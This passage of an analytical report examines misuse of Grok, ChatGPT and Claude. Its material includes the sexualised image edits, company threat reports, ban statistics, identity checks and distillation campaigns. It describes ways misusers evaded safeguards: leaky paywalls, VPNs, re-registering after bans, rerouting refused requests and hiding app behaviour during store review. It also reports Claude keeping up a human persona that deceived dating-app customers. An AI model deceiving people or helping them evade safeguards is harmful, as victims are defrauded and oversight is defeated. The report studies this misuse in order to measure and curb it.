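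None of the percentages measures consent, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess it. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, although some showed invented people. Most people in the edited photographs had probably not consented. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to another person's post, but that figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot.

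Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures. The rest probably showed ordinary users and minor influencers, whereas the models of real people on Civitai mostly depicted celebrities. Grok needed only a single photograph of a person, which X supplied, rather than an add-on trained on that person.

The percentages are shares of images, not of users. About 8,500 people requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that prolific posters produced a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January. If a few people make most of the images, the share of users who misuse Grok could be much lower than 41%.

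### The limit to paying users

The number of sexualised images depends on two quantities:

sexualised images = images made × share that are sexualised

X first tried restricting Grok's image editing to paying users. Charging mainly reduces the number of images people make, while blocking certain content reduces the share that are sexualised.

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ, perhaps because of time zones), X limited image generation by the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The feature had been free, with daily limits. Non-subscribers who asked for an image received a message inviting them to subscribe, though 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as "pretty leaky". Subscribers could still ask for the same pictures as before.

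Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the restriction but give no figure. AI Forensics found that verified users, who generally pay for that status, requested 22% of the images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept requesting images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The real drop would be smaller if many people paid to keep the feature.

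Payment might also deter people by making them easier to identify. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* notes that subscribers have given X their personal and card details. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the charge might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but called it "the monetisation of abuse". It added that convictions for intimate image abuse are rare. Investigators may not always need payment records. The Centre for Information Resilience used posts from before the paywall to find full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders.

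Much of the misuse of Grok was casual, with people joining a trend in the replies to someone else's post, so charging for image editing could have had a larger effect on this misuse than on voice-cloning fraud.

### Blocking the images themselves

On 14 or 15 January X announced that no one, including subscribers, could use the @Grok account to create "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to stop all users of Grok and X from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where this is illegal. It was not immediately clear which countries this covered, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

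AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half between 25 December and 1 January to under 10% on 13 and 14 January, and it takes this as a sign of new safeguards. But the second measurement was made after the paywall was introduced and before, or just as, X announced the block. X may have started blocking before it announced this. Paying users may also have been less interested in bikini pictures, or the trend may have been fading.

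AI Forensics could test the second explanation with the images it has already collected. If about half of the images that verified users requested before 9 January also showed minimal attire, the change in who could use the feature would not explain the fall in the share of such images.

Suppose the paywall cut the number of images by 78% and blocking caused the entire fall in the sexualised share, from 53% to 10%. Of every 100 images before the changes, 53 were sexualised. The paywall leaves 22 images, about 12 of them sexualised, and blocking reduces those 12 to about 2. In this order the paywall seems to have the larger effect, since it removes 41 sexualised images and blocking removes 10. If blocking had come first, it would have removed 43 and the paywall only 8. On these assumptions the two measures are about equally strong, because each removes roughly four-fifths of the sexualised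 images it is applied to.

Later tests showed gaps in the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In March, shortly before a court hearing, the Dutch organisation Offlimits used Grok to make a video of an undressed person. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when its testers said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These results show that people could still get such images, but not how often Grok refused, so they can't be compared with the January figures.

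### The separate app and website

The January restrictions on the @Grok account did not cover Grok's own app and website. Just after the paywall went up, The Edge Singapore reported that the app still made pictures for people who had not subscribed, so someone blocked on X could try again there for free. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that people could still generate sexual content in private on the app and website.

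The images there could also be much more explicit. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so this isn't an estimate of what people usually do with the app. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that identifies child sexual abuse material, had found that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

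Nobody outside the company can tell how many users moved from X to the app, because the app doesn't publish its images. The fall on X therefore probably overstates the fall in images made with Grok. The fall on X may still have spared some women from finding altered photographs of themselves under their own posts, although users can upload images made in the app to X afterwards.

### Regulators' findings and the companies' replies

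Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and authorities in France, Britain, California and the EU opened investigations that month. The first major ruling came from Amsterdam, where Offlimits had sued. X and xAI argued that their terms of service prohibited such content and that they had taken measures to block it. According to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, the judges doubted that these measures worked and cited the video Offlimits had made.

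The order of 26 March forbids the companies to make images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also bars X from offering Grok on its platform while people can use Grok to make illegal images. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the companies must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if they disobey. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

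In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. It concluded in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner also considered the current safeguards insufficient and recommended that X suspend Grok until it had better ones. The companies disputed the findings and said they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). xAI agreed to some of the recommendations, but the commissioner has no power to enforce the others.

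The British and EU cases are still undecided. Ofcom, the British regulator, is now concentrating on X's duties concerning illegal content and has not issued even provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for other breaches of EU digital rules, including deceptive blue checkmarks, and did not concern Grok, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X is challenging that fine in court. The EU's new ban on nudification, which covers general image tools without adequate safeguards, could also apply to Grok.

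The companies have said little outside these proceedings. X stated in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies," when AFP and Reuters asked for comment.

### Was the marketing a better guide than the policy?

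xAI's policy was the better guide to the kind of misuse. It mentioned people's likenesses and children, whereas "Spicy Mode" suggested sexual images of nobody in particular. Even the policy was not a perfect match, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is arguably not pornographic, and much of the January material was of that sort.

xAI's policy gave no reason to expect more misuse of Grok than of its rivals, because most developers prohibit harassment or abuse, as Klyman found. Marketing varies more between companies, so it is more likely to predict the amount of misuse. xAI had promoted a setting for nudity, and Musk treated bikini edits as a joke while women were complaining about them. The marketing was an accurate sign that xAI would tolerate sexual edits.

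I still would not call Spicy Mode the cause, because it belonged to Grok's website and the flood of images happened on X, more than four months after Spicy Mode launched. Both may have resulted from xAI's reluctance to restrict its product. The 404 Media article from May 2025 was a better predictor than the marketing or the policy, because it described the same misuse of the same account seven months earlier. Anyone could have repeated the test in a minute, since users did not have to get around any safeguard.

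Evidence from rival tools offers some support for the idea that safeguards mattered most. The Centre for Information Resilience writes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana "far less visibly" at scale, and credits basic measures such as filtering prompts. The comparison is flawed, partly because ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures under the victim's photograph, so the same amount of abuse would attract much less attention.

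A fair comparison would cover perhaps 20 image tools. People who don't know the tools' records would rate how permissive each tool's marketing was, using only material published before any scandal. Researchers would send every tool the same editing requests, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and record how often it complied. They would also need the developers' own figures for misuse per thousand edits, because relying on public posts would make tools that people use in private look safer than they are.

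The sample should include tools with daring advertisements and strict filters, and tools with sober advertisements and weak filters. If tools with daring advertisements were misused more than others that refused just as often, the advertisements were probably attracting people who wanted to misuse the tools. If tools that refused equally often were misused equally often, the advertisements were only a sign of weak filters, which a tester can measure directly.

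## ChatGPT and Claude: ordinary use, reported misuse and account bans

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because it posted them publicly, but conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are private, and most of what the public knows about their misuse comes from the two companies. Both chatbots are sold as general-purpose assistants, which covers nearly any task involving words or code. The companies' usage studies, threat reports and counts of banned accounts each cover a different part of what people do with the chatbots.

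### What people do with ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI and outside economists published a study of how consumers use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* called it the largest such study to date. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. An automated system designed to protect users' privacy sorted the messages by task.

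According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, almost 78% of ChatGPT use was for practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) or looking for information (21.3%). Programming was a small share. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework their own text, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

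The study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so it provides little information about companies that build on OpenAI's models. Claude's customers may also have different usage habits.

The study cannot measure misuse either, because its categories describe tasks, not aims. If a fraudster asks for a message to a victim to be translated into Spanish, the study counts the request as translation. The sample would also be too small to catch rare misuse. If one conversation in a million were part of a fraud, the sample of 1.5 million would include only one or two. But one in a million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day is still 2,500 messages.

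### Three cases from Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

Anthropic writes that the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Having Claude only correct the grammar in a fraudster's email is not novel, so the report would leave out such cases even if there were thousands of them. The number of cases in each area therefore doesn't show which kinds of misuse are common.

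Many of the cases needed only ordinary skills. In Kenya, one user had Claude produce political posts in batches of 50. The user supplied the subject, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The user applied the same template, word for word, to posts for Kenyan retail brands.

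Claude mainly reworded messages the user had already decided on, and most writing requests to ChatGPT also involve this. Anthropic put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation reaches, because the posts did not spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers.

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for translation and office work, such as finding suppliers, comparing prices and drafting requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and the emails hid who would receive them. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane by itself. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for their director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

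Those briefings suggest that the cases companies find are a biased sample. Someone who asks a chatbot only for the purchasing emails, and writes the incriminating briefing themselves, would be much harder to identify.

A China-based app studio misused Claude's ability to hold a conversation. It built over 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude, and the rest belonged to paid workers who could appear on video calls if a customer became suspicious. Customers paid to keep chatting. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

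The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the lie. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, even when customers mentioned serious illness.

OpenAI used to review each GPT-3 customer's purpose. The review was meant for businesses like this studio, but it might not have helped, because the studio could have described and demonstrated a role-play app. It had already prepared its apps for similar inspections by including a control that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them.

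### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable. This could be because the safeguards on those models worked, but there are several other possible explanations.

One is exposure. The general public could not use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview at all. The report describes Fable 5 as a recent model, so people probably had less time to misuse it than the older ones. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the report had 40 unrelated cases, Fable had handled 5% of all use in the period, and its safeguards made no difference. The chance that none of the cases would involve Fable is

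0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

If Fable had handled only 2% of use, the chance would be about 45%.

Many misusers also didn't need the strongest model, since a cheaper one can write 50 tweets or flirtatious messages to a stranger. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, so it would omit a group that used Fable skilfully enough to escape notice.

One case provides better evidence because Anthropic could see what its safeguards did. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude, using only two of the weaker Claude models. Anthropic attributes this to the automated filters that block such work on its stronger models. It estimates that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger one could have. The filters therefore seem to have reduced Claude's contribution, though they did not stop the researcher from using it.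 They cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects, so this result can't be extended to election posts or dating apps.

### Paperwork for propagandists

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it feared that people would use language models to write misleading news. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations with a similar aim, but only one used ChatGPT mainly to write for the public.

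The Russian operation ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. However, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did much of the institute's published research.

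In their reports, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima an email that appeared to come from the local education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But it also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are a poor measure of their influence, and what they tell a chatbot is likely to be exaggerated too.

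OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had stopped at that level. The rating measures how far the operation spread, not how much ChatGPT contributed. If OpenAI had banned the accounts a year earlier, the operators would have had to write their reports another way, but they could still have hired researchers and forged an email. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before modern AI, though AI had made some of the work easier.

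The Iranian operation is closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 such articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

Other groups have used ChatGPT for clerical work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to criticise the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT to write social media posts, and also to polish work reports, extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets.

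OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. The Russian operators used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around this, as did the Iranian operators and the people behind a separate operation that OpenAI described in August 2026. A country block evidently does not stop a state-backed group, but threat reports can't show how many less determined people it deters, because those people never open an account.

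Fraudsters have also used ChatGPT for translation and drafting. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used it to translate messages and invent personas for a "task scam". Victims of these scams do simple online jobs and then have to pay to collect their supposed earnings. According to the article's headline, OpenAI says that ChatGPT flags more scams than it fuels. Even if that is true of the number of requests, ChatGPT could still assist more fraud than it prevents, because a person who asks about a suspicious text is usually protecting one bank account, while a fraudster can send one well-translated message to thousands of people.

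### Does "assistant" predict any particular misuse?

The word "assistant" is almost useless for predicting a particular misuse. It also can't explain why people misuse one chatbot more than another, because rival chatbots are described in much the same way.

Data on ordinary use are a better guide to the form misuse takes. People mostly ask ChatGPT for guidance, information and help with text they already have. The Kenyan user wanted existing messages reworded, the Moscow manager wanted emails in three languages, and the Russian operators in Latin America wanted help with reports. An analyst could have guessed from the usage study alone that propagandists would want help editing their documents. OpenAI's early lists of dangers focused instead on text the public would see.

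The misuser's job may predict misuse even better. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova using Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan material into Russian-language articles. A Chinese cyber-police unit used Claude to compile daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. These people already did such work, and Claude let them do more of it. A developer could therefore anticipate misuse of a general assistant by listing the occupations that harm people and identifying which parts of each involve writing, research or code.

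Such a list would still not show how common each misuse is. The connection between an editor and an editing tool is also easy to see after reading the case. In a proper test, one group of forecasters would rank likely misuses from a chatbot's description, and another group would do so from the description and the usage data. Researchers would score both groups against a random sample of accounts banned for harmful use, because published cases over-represent unusual ones.

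### Millions of banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The other figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and its later reports on the first and second halves of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
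|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Bans fell by 37% and then more than doubled. Harmful use of Claude probably did not follow the same path.

The totals are counts, not rates, and they cover more than harmful use. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaching its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it does not serve. It banned several biologists partly or wholly because of where they were using Claude, and states that it does not assert that they intended harm. A student who uses a VPN to do homework from an unsupported country could also be counted.

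The number of banned accounts can also exceed the number of people or companies behind them. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news, and companies that copy Claude's abilities have used thousands of fake accounts at a time. Bans can also include accounts that were not themselves misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance Russian team that was developing software for armed drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic closed all nine, the number of banned accounts rose by nine, although only one had been used for weapons.

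In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about 0.12% of its bans. This would equal the share of mistaken bans only if every wrongly banned customer appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, but some customers will not bother to appeal. Operators of throwaway accounts have little reason to, which keeps the number of appeals low compared with the number of bans.

Anthropic's child-safety figures rose more steeply. The company reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, about eight times as many. It detects some of this content by matching files' hashes with those of known abuse images. Claude can't generate images, so users must have uploaded any images found this way. Because the figures are counts of items, a single user with a large collection or an improvement in detection could account for much of the rise.

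### The 832 accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most quoted result is that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware or for related preparation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) correctly gives this as a share of 832 accounts. A news report that shortened it to "67% of banned accounts prepared cyberattacks" would be misleading, because the figure covers only accounts banned for malicious cyber activity.

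Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those that had broken the cyber-related parts of its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026, so everyone in the sample was suspected of hacking or something close to it. The finding that two-thirds had worked on attack tools describes the methods used within this group. It doesn't show how common hacking is among all accounts that break Anthropic's rules.

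The ban totals show how large the difference is. In numbers, the 67.3% is

0.673 × 832 ≈ 560 accounts

Anthropic banned about 2.14 million accounts in 2025, and the 560 accounts in the analysis equal roughly 0.03% of that total. The comparison is approximate because the two periods differ by a few months and Anthropic may have banned other accounts for hacking that it left out of the analysis. But even if it had banned ten times as many for writing malware, they would still be well under 1% of the total.

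The 67.3% may not describe hackers in general either. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so hackers who used Claude only for harmless-looking preparation are probably under-represented. Safeguards can detect malicious code relatively easily, but a request to summarise a company's public staff list could come from a hacker or a recruiter.

The analysis is more useful for comparing the accounts with one another. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk attackers, and that they differ instead in how well they get AI to coordinate the stages of an attack. The way the sample was selected affects this conclusion too, but less severely, because the comparison is between people who were all caught.

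### What happens after a ban

A ban stops the use of one account, but it may not reduce misuse if the user returns, as several people did in the published cases.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operators regained access within days, and within weeks they were developing the service through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. The Bangladeshi user's 29 accounts also suggest that new accounts are easy to open. Anthropic expects further attempts.

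Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign because OpenAI had told it about people who returned to ChatGPT after being banned. The people behind such a campaign may therefore return to a chatbot that banned them and also use another. OpenAI's warning also led to a second ban, which would have been less likely if the companies had not shared their findings.

Refusals have a similar weakness. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help a Chinese user with an operation against Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. According to CyberScoop, the user returned weeks later with requests indicating that the operation had gone ahead. OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account connected with an effort that employed hundreds of people and also used locally run Chinese AI models. Closing that account would have removed a small part of the operation's resources.

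A ban can also come after Claude has done most of the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban ended the design work but did not affect the system.

Sometimes the banned users did not use the chatbot to make their main product. An operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed expert group called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* states that the operators used ChatGPT to write social media comments, but not the articles on the institute's website, many of which they copied from real academics. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations about a week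 later, reports that the website still displayed its papers and its list of experts, some of whom had never heard of the institute.

The best evidence that enforcement changed behaviour concerns Stop News, a Russian operation that apparently came back after OpenAI and other companies disrupted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operators generated far fewer images than before and concentrated on text, including scripts for short videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had independently observed that their use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published reports on them.

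VIGINUM's observation is valuable because it didn't depend on what OpenAI could see on its own platform. If the operators had switched to another company's image generator, their posts would still have contained AI-generated images. The timing does not prove that the bans stopped the images, since the operators may have found that they attracted too few readers to justify making them. The operation continued, so enforcement may have changed the kind of misuse without reducing the amount of propaganda.

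These cases cannot show what share of banned users return, because a company cannot distinguish people who give up from people who return with a convincing new identity. If a company bans 1,000 misusers and later recognises 100 of them, the number who came back could be 100 or 900.

This problem is easier to avoid with influence operations, because much of their output is public. Investigators could count a network's weekly posts before and after a ban, and compare the change with the change in similar networks whose accounts were still open. If the banned network kept posting at the same rate, the ban would have recorded the misuse but done little to reduce it. Private fraud has no equivalent output to count, so companies would have to link new accounts to old ones through payment details, phone numbers or documents. Misusers who open accounts through resellers or with random email addresses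 supply few of these.

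## Identity checks for access to advanced models

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for identity documents, mainly those who want to use a strong model for security work that would also help an attacker, or whose accounts look suspicious. The checks make it harder for banned users to return, because a second passport is much harder to get than the new email address they would otherwise need, which takes minutes to set up. Most everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude still requires no document.

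### What OpenAI verifies

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API before giving them access to advanced models and some extra features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a product may require a business check, an identity check or both.

For the business check, an organisation supplies its legal name and address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and ask how the organisation intends to use its products. For the identity check, a person photographs an original government document and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

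Lingo, the telephone carrier in the fake Biden case, agreed to collect similar details from its business customers. These details establish that a company or person exists and give investigators a name to start from, but they reveal little about what the customer will do.

OpenAI has extra requirements for people who want help with sensitive cybersecurity work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the flaws, or may have copied the code from a company they plan to attack. Since the request is the same in both cases, OpenAI also considers who is asking. It launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Two months later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of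 teams.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Approved customers get fewer refusals from certain models. There are two levels, Blue for mostly defensive work and Red for simulated attacks and advanced research. OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity, intended use and potential to improve other people's security. By reviewing intended use, it has brought back part of the purpose review it once applied to GPT-3, for a much narrower group.

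Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. The key prevents a thief from getting into the account with only a stolen password.

### What Anthropic verifies

Anthropic requires some customers to supply identity documents before they can use particular capabilities, as its *Identity verification on Claude* explains. It also requests documents when it notices signs that a customer is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans these customers' accounts if they fail the check.

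Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and its rules broadly resemble OpenAI's.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | Examples of the work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking software patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, vulnerability research |
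| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

Individuals applying to Anthropic for access need a photo ID and may need a selfie. Organisations also supply their registration number and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence that others can check, such as a testing accreditation in the firm's name. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

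Organisations must also attest to their security measures. Anthropic accepts their word for some, such as background checks on staff, but its software enforces others. For example, it blocks access if an organisation's API keys last longer than seven days. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model, and anyone who has the key can use the account it belongs to. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Verifying the identity of the key's rightful owner would not have stopped them, but a seven-day limit would have forced them to steal a new key to continue.

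Anthropic also excludes some customers because of who owns them. Since September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) has barred organisations anywhere in the world that are controlled by companies from unsupported countries, including any that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A games studio in Dublin that is majority-owned by a Chinese company may not use Claude even to write dialogue. Anthropic introduced the rule because companies in restricted countries had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

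### How a check could reduce misuse

Identity checks may deter some people from misuse because they fear being traced. A company could test this by requesting identity documents from accounts its investigators had already judged harmful, just before banning them, and from a group of ordinary accounts at the same time. It would then count how many people in each group left without supplying any. Some honest people would also leave, because they value their privacy or can't find their passport, so the sign of deterrence would be a much higher dropout rate in the harmful group. The comparison would cover only people from countries whose documents the company accepts.

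Checks could also exclude people who would have misused the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to test this, because applicants they turn down can generally keep using the ordinary models. Each company could compare how often refused and approved applicants had broken its rules on those models before applying. If the refused group had a clearly worse record, the check would be excluding people more likely to misuse the model, but if the records were about the same, it would mostly be rejecting people with unusual paperwork.

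A case from Anthropic shows why identity is only a rough guide to intent. A researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal toxins that could help develop painkillers or, potentially, paralysing agents. Anthropic had designed its biological filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect intent in such research, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. But an identity check would have revealed the researcher's name and employer, and many people with respectable employers do research that others could abuse.

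An identity document can also link accounts that seem unrelated. If a banned person tries to verify a second account with the same passport, the company can reject the attempt. If this works, both the number of accounts per misuse operation and the operation's total activity should fall. Fewer accounts alone could mean that the operators were using each one more heavily.

Neither company appears to have published these figures, or counts of misuse before and after it introduced a check. Anthropic does not report how many suspicious users it has asked for documents or how many failed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" when combined with other safeguards. OpenAI gives no measurement of that reduction.

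### Illicit distillation

The hardest test of identity checks so far comes from companies that want to copy a rival's model. Developers routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Illicit distillation uses a rival's answers in breach of its terms of use. Developers anticipated this at least broadly, since many of the usage policies that Klyman examined forbade customers to build a competing service.

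In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get over 16 million replies from Claude. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo described campaigns, mostly based in China, that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

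Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies. It gives a total number of exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one group, over 3,500 active at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
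| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | None given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day episode |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies obtained conversations less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up the service to collect training data.

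It's debatable how much of this counts as deliberate harm. Copying a competitor's product mainly hurts the competitor. But many of the accounts used false or borrowed identities and stolen payment details, which harms the people whose identities or payment details were used. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, an engineer, unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies this way.

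The totals in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the figure from February. This doesn't show that distillation grew twelvefold, because the two disclosures cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic improved its detection in between. The totals also don't show what the 2025 ownership rule achieved. To measure the rule's effect, Anthropic would have to apply its current detection methods to records from before September 2025 and publish the result.

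The rule failed to keep these companies out. It works best against companies that are open about their owners, but MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

Identity document checks may have worked better, but the disclosures don't show whether they did, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the fraudulent accounts it had asked for documents. If it had asked few of them, the campaigns show that false names got past the ordinary sign-up process but provide little evidence about passport checks.

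### What a limit of one account per person could do

The account numbers give some idea of how much a stricter check could achieve. In the ten-day episode, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts:

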